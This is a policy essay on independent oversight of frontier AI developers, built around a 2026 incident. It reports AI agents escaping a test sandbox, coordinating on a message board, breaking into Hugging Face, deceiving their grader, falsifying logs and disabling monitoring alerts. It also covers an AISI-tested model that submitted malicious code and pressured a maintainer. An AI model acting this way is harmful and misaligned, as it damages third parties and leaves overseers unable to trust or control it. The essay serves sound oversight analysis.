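The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The country has no legal right to test models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, no compulsory incident reports, no power to halt a release and no official definition of how much risk is acceptable. The lack of a definition affects all the other gaps. If AISI had a right of access and found that a model gave some help to a would-be bomb maker, it would still need a standard for deciding whether that help was too much.

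The committee wants Parliament to place a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside an international convention and narrower rules for known risks. The main difficulty, which the committee acknowledges in its report, is that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, make most of the leading models. The UK could set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but it could do much less about a model that a foreign company uses only internally or one that anyone can download.

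### Four levels of assurance

A law that required only "an audit" would leave open what kind. TÜV audited PIP twelve times, and METR's examination of Anthropic's research figures was also a kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues try to distinguish audits with four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a reader should place in an auditor's conclusion.

At the first level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly draws conclusions about a particular AI system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a minimum for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, which they propose as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's word, and examines the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions.

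An auditor at the two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, would assume even less, and at AAL-4 could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither level is yet feasible, technically or organizationally. A developer could, for example, show the auditor one model and secretly use another. To rule this out at AAL-4, the auditor would need a reliable way to confirm that the model it tested is the one in use and that the company has no undisclosed models. The paper recommends research and trials to make such checks possible.

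PIP's auditors worked at something like the lowest level. They relied on false design files and overlooked the genuine records of gel purchases. Much of the practical benefit of moving up a level comes from seeing evidence that the company did not create for the auditor, such as those purchase records. At an AI developer, this evidence might be a log of computing use or an interview with an engineer who had argued against a release.

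Several of the paper's other recommendations address failures seen in the earlier cases. Auditors should be free to choose their own tests and criteria instead of confirming the company's, which would reduce the risk that both miss the same problem. They should also look beyond the company's released products. An audit's conclusions should lapse when the facts they rest on change, because a company can alter a model or its safeguards within days. The paper therefore recommends occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company is run, automated monitoring of the systems that change most often, and a new review after a major release or incident.

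Many of the authors work for organizations that test or assess AI, so their enthusiasm for auditing is unsurprising, but they do not claim that it already works well. On their scale, an auditor hired under the Joint Commitment this month could at best provide a level of assurance that does not rule out deception by the company.

### Examiners who stay in the building

Unlike visiting auditors, resident examiners stay at a company and can watch it make decisions. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena. In the United States, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper that names no author, recommends a dedicated team of federal examiners at each company that develops the most advanced models. It takes the idea from the oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants.

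Under this plan, national laboratories and several federal agencies would first write a common scale of hazards covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require certain safeguards. Examiners would have full access to a company's facilities and models, and would test whether its safeguards matched the hazard level. They would deal only with national security, not with business decisions or content moderation.

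A common scale would remove one weakness of the present system, in which OpenAI and Anthropic measure different dangers and set their own thresholds. The paper is less clear about what would happen if the examiners objected to a release. It proposes penalties for companies that conceal serious risks in AI for defense, but does not say who could block the release of any other model.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

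| Bill | Who tests the models | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A license before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company used a model internally, not just before it sold one. This matters because a model could speed up AI research or attack other companies' systems before any customer has seen it. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three bills, but object that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. They also say the MONITOR Act's licenses would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official.

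Resident examiners have a mixed record in other industries. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it oversaw, but many could not evaluate the plants' safety plans. The FAA had an office dedicated to Boeing and still did not understand MCAS. Being on site did not help much when officials lacked expertise or never saw the document that contained the crucial evidence. Examiners at an AI developer should therefore have access to internal memos and records of disagreements as well as to facilities and models. Brundage and colleagues recommend access that includes governance records and interviews with staff.

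Examiners can also become too familiar with a developer, a problem Ball and his colleagues found among FDA investigators who kept returning to the same plant. An examiner who spends years at one developer may come to share its assumptions about what is normal. Rotating examiners between developers would help and would also let them compare practices, but each company would worry about what they might reveal to its rivals.

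### The argument for starting with transparency

Some supporters of stronger oversight would begin with disclosure, because nobody yet knows which rules would work. According to the Carnegie report, lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. Under a law like SB 53, developers design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while the government checks their claims. Lawmakers can then use the information to write better rules.

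OpenAI takes a similar view in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It wants governments to agree on common safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn more. It also supports independent assessments and public bodies that evaluate models before release.

The argument is persuasive where ignorance is the obstacle to setting rules. Nobody could have written a sensible limit for AI-driven research in 2023, when no company had measured it. But SB 53, which aims to produce evidence, collects only some of the evidence needed. Under it, the state gathers few reports of near misses and publishes no figures for individual companies, and legislators removed its audit requirement before it passed. California can read developers' claims but has little means under the law of checking them. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and fuller reports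 of serious incidents.

Transparency also works only if somebody acts on what it reveals. The EU's rules are better designed for this because the AI Office can read a document, then test the model, and then request a change. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, in which a regulator starts gently and keeps harsher measures in reserve. A state with just the lowest level can only ask for better behavior.

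### Cost, secrecy, capture and expertise

Cost is probably the weakest objection to outside checks on the largest developers. A thorough annual audit that cost $5 million would take 1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large. Delay could cost a developer much more, since a month's wait may let a competitor release first. Auditing a model during development would shorten the wait, and a rule that applied to every large developer would reduce the advantage of skipping audits. Smaller companies have a better case for lighter duties. SB 53 doesn't require them to publish a framework, but they must still issue a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.

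Leaks are a more serious concern. An outsider with full access could reveal a training method or, worse, help someone steal a model. A spy agency that couldn't recruit an engineer might try to recruit an examiner instead. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary, while the board and in some cases the regulator would get the full report. This would protect secrets reasonably well, but the public would have to trust the auditor, as readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic already must.

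It is harder to justify trusting an auditor or regulator that has reasons to please someone. A company that pays its auditor can obviously put pressure on it, so Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They would also make auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a developer. They want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

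Public officials can come under pressure too. The Commerce Department's AI center, CAISI, is supposed to be independent, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. A president who wants American companies to stay ahead of China might not welcome a finding that delays a release. Government testers don't have to keep a client, as auditors do, but they need protection from their own superiors. Using both government testers and outside auditors makes it less likely that the same pressure will silence everyone.

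The shortage of experts makes all of this harder. Trump cited it as a reason for self-policing, saying it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. One of the Carnegie report's authors now works for California's Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. There is no sign that any of them acted improperly, but the state and the companies are recruiting from the same few people, and the companies can usually pay more.

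A shortage of experts is a reason to build up the regulator gradually, but not to leave developers to check themselves. METR has shown that a small outside group can find weaknesses in a large company's reasoning if it gets the evidence. It is less clear how quickly a government can do the same at several companies at once. The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act is long by the standards of AI, as Hashim and colleagues complain, but a regulator that started next month with untrained staff might do little more than read the paperwork. Congress could give the regulator its emergency powers and hiring budget immediately, and phase in routine tests as staff arrive. The draft already does part of this by letting the Commerce Secretary order an emergency halt almost at once.

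## OpenAI's checks and the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in May, June and early July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and OpenAI discovered a week later that its models were responsible.

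The models were working as agents, meaning they used software tools and carried out long tasks with little supervision. Their test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that contacted one another on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released.

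The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The intrusion was serious but far from a catastrophe, and it shows in unusual detail how a developer's checks fail before the stakes are higher.

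### The signs before the attack

OpenAI's report, published on 26 August, supplies most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the hacking test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
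| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown AI system | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's network | Began stopping the tests |
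| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion | Told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Told the public |

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym but let the test continue. Philips had likewise identified its foam problem years before its recall. In both cases, better detection would have achieved little unless somebody also acted on what was found.

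The same information also failed to reach the right people. One team saw the message board in May and the on-call staff saw it in June, but OpenAI says its significance was not apparent to the leaders who responded to the July outage. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem and repaired the software competently, but the agents were still looking for ways to cheat and soon found new ones.

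The delay also meant that OpenAI kept training the research model while agents had unintended access to the message board and the internet. Training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that this kind of behavior had become more common as the run went on.

OpenAI's own test results contained another clue. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. Many were probably impossible, since Wijk and colleagues report that the test's creators think 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task can only give up or cheat, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. OpenAI could have given the agents a way to stop and say that a task looked broken,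 and it now trains its models to do this. Dropping every unsolved task was not a good option, because some may just have been hard.

### The staff warnings

The New York Times reported on 29 September that two employees had warned OpenAI's top executives months before the attack. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the story. In emails that the newspaper saw, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures as a result.

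The warning matches a specific gap that OpenAI later acknowledged, which was that its monitors of models' reasoning did not cover the tests in which the attack began. The warning also resembles the questions that Boeing's representatives asked about MCAS, which people on the same program answered.

Outside researchers who had found security flaws at OpenAI also told the newspaper that the company at first ignored them, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. Large companies receive many mistaken security reports, so these accounts are weaker evidence than the emails. But they suggest that OpenAI's trouble with warnings went beyond one test.

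### Who detected the attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, and the state's account of the detection appears to differ from the company's. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says that its monitoring tool produced an alert on 19 July, and that nothing at the time connected the alert to Hugging Face.

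The two accounts are largely compatible because they concern different discoveries. OpenAI's tool detected agents attacking OpenAI's own network, which they had kept doing after Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because of the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible.

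OpenAI can therefore say that it detected its agents' misconduct itself, but it did so six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and it needed Hugging Face's help to learn about that attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI confirmed in its report that an internal team had seen an agent get onto the internet in May.

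Officials also heard about the attack before OpenAI understood its own role. Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch about the credentials, according to a Reuters report that Saunders relays in *AIPolitics 25*. OpenAI told Reuters that its reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when asked which. A spokesperson later said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident.

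California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The attack killed or injured no one, and KQED notes that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The law does cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and the agents tried to falsify records of their work, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether this was such a case.

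The EU's reporting duties may have had a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. If so, they would not have covered the model behind about 95 percent of the agents.

### Why the framework did not prevent it

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses test results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. The framework was therefore of limited use during a test, when OpenAI did not yet know what the model could do. OpenAI was also never going to release the main model in the attack, so there was no launch decision that would have required someone to judge its safeguards. And the framework does not track the risk that a model escapes control.

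OpenAI had a good reason to remove some protections, since testers can't measure what a model can do if it refuses to try. The company switched off the filters that normally block hacking and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the model. That environment became the main barrier between a model skilled at hacking and the internet, but some of its software had flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

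| Safeguard | Did it cover the July tests? |
|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous hacking requests | No, OpenAI switched them off to measure the models' full ability |
| Standing instructions that tell a product's model to stay within bounds | No, the tests used lighter instructions |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | No |
| Monitors that read a model's reasoning | No, although they covered many training runs and most internal coding work |
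| Isolation from the internet | Yes, but the agents escaped |
| Security alerts on OpenAI's network | Yes, but staff let the test continue after the June alert |

OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the conduct. This is nearly true by definition for the filters that block hacking. The task in ExploitGym is to hack, so those filters would have flagged the test itself, whether or not an agent stayed inside the environment.

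The other safeguards are more relevant. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that giving models the instructions and software setup used in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. It also ran its review model on some of the July records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. These results suggest that OpenAI could have kept several protections without ruining the test. But the company calls the experiments preliminary, and it may have run the first one on other models because it had locked away the main one.

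OpenAI also says that its current monitors of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what to look for. An earlier page would have helped only if the recipient stopped the test. OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June alert was genuine, so this rule would have required responders to pause the test if somebody had classed the alert as severe enough.

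OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This requirement closes the gap that let the July tests run without monitoring, but it also makes OpenAI more dependent on the monitors. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a worrying disclosure from early October that OpenAI had found agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

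### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI was not required to publish as much as it did, as Platformer points out, or to let anyone else investigate. It invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to its offices. The researchers had agreed to two days there but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back to examine more data. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs on the same day.

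The access was generous in some ways. The team read or analyzed about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

The scope was much narrower. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behavior between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The following subjects were out of scope:

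- the agents' misconduct in training since May
- their attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, and whether its planned fixes were adequate

The outsiders could therefore study what the agents did but not why OpenAI failed to stop them. The public has only OpenAI's account of why the late-May sighting led nowhere and why on-call staff let the test continue in June. OpenAI is candid about both in its report and says that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, but this is still a company's assessment of its own failure. Neither report fully explains why OpenAI did not stop the tests after finding the message board or why it limited the investigators' scope, two questions raised in Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

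Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their investigation. The records were too long for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One account did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The team could not rule out that its AI assistants had misled it. Investigators should avoid relying on a model related to the ones they are investigating, although this team needed the help.

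OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They stand by their findings, but admit that some of their decisions about drafting and redaction were affected by not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. A regulator with a legal right of entry would not depend on such invitations.

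### What the outsiders added

Even with these limits, the second report offers a different explanation of the attack. OpenAI's technical report explains it mainly as cheating, with agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the program grading them would also check how they had obtained them. Most of their effort went into fooling that program. The researchers think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers.

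OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the same worry about the grader, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. That difference matters for prevention. If agents were only trying to get answers, a company could hide the answers better. But agents trying to deceive their grader threaten every test the company runs, including those it uses to decide whether a model is safe.

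The reports also seem to disagree about tampering. OpenAI says the tampering it observed never affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 of their records, or roughly 7 percent, where an agent appeared to run one command but had secretly substituted another. The two statements may refer to different copies of the records, and all the false entries the team found were small experiments. But self-assessment depends on accurate records, and the agents being tested were learning to falsify them. PIP's auditors at least knew that the people writing the company's records had an interest in the result.

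METR has since asked developers to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. At OpenAI, the team could not run the main model, and how the behavior arose in training was out of scope.

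### California's lawsuit

California is the first outsider that has tried to compel answers. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th, and sued on 16 November. Bonta had some influence over the company before the investigation because he had approved its restructuring in 2025 in return for binding safety commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

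The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. It also says OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information.

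According to Xinhua's account, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and the total depends on what counts as losing control. But the state says it can't tell, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

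OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed escapes of their own, which supports his point about the industry. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI let a test continue after the June alert, and its long report on one incident doesn't address the dozens of others in the complaint.

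OpenAI's own report supports the state's claim about poor monitoring. The deception claim is harder to assess, because it depends on what the company had promised and whether those promises covered internal tests. Foreseeability is easier to assess than deception but less clear than poor monitoring. Nobody had seen hundreds of agents mount an attack together before, but after May OpenAI had reason to expect that some agents would get out again.

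### Why the suit uses older laws

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Public nuisance is usually associated more with polluting factories than with computer experiments.

SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, does not appear in the caption or the complaint's introduction. It could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices and a plaintiff can use it to enforce other statutes. The introduction alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which might support a claim under SB 53 if those policies were part of the company's published framework.

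The older laws suit the state's purpose better. SB 53 gives California no power to stop a model and, if KQED is right, did not require OpenAI to report this attack. Under the older laws, a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from illegal practices.

The state is seeking fines of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, the total would be $3.5 million. A count based on misleading statements to customers could go much higher. Even so, court orders would probably affect OpenAI more than penalties on this scale.

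A lawsuit is a slow and expensive substitute for routine oversight. The state began investigating after the damage was done, and it is still arguing about documents that an examiner with access to OpenAI's offices could have read in June. If the case reaches trial, though, OpenAI's staff may have to explain under oath why they let the test continue.

### When the public evaluator fails

Putting a government body in charge of such tests would not by itself have prevented the problem. Also in July 2026, AISI, the UK's AI testing institute, lost control of a test of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute says no harm resulted. Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's earlier incident report as evidence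 that improvised message boards have also appeared among other companies' agents.

AISI had no model to release and no customers waiting, so commercial pressure can't explain its mistake. Its method was much like OpenAI's. It had switched off the model's hacking safeguards to see what the model could do. It had also left internet access on, so the model did not need to escape. Anthropic described the test conditions in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In this case a developer was examining what had gone wrong in a public evaluator's test, a reversal of their usual roles.

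The institute then replayed the scenario to find out whether the model had misunderstood its situation. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's stated views to restrain it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they believe the target is real.
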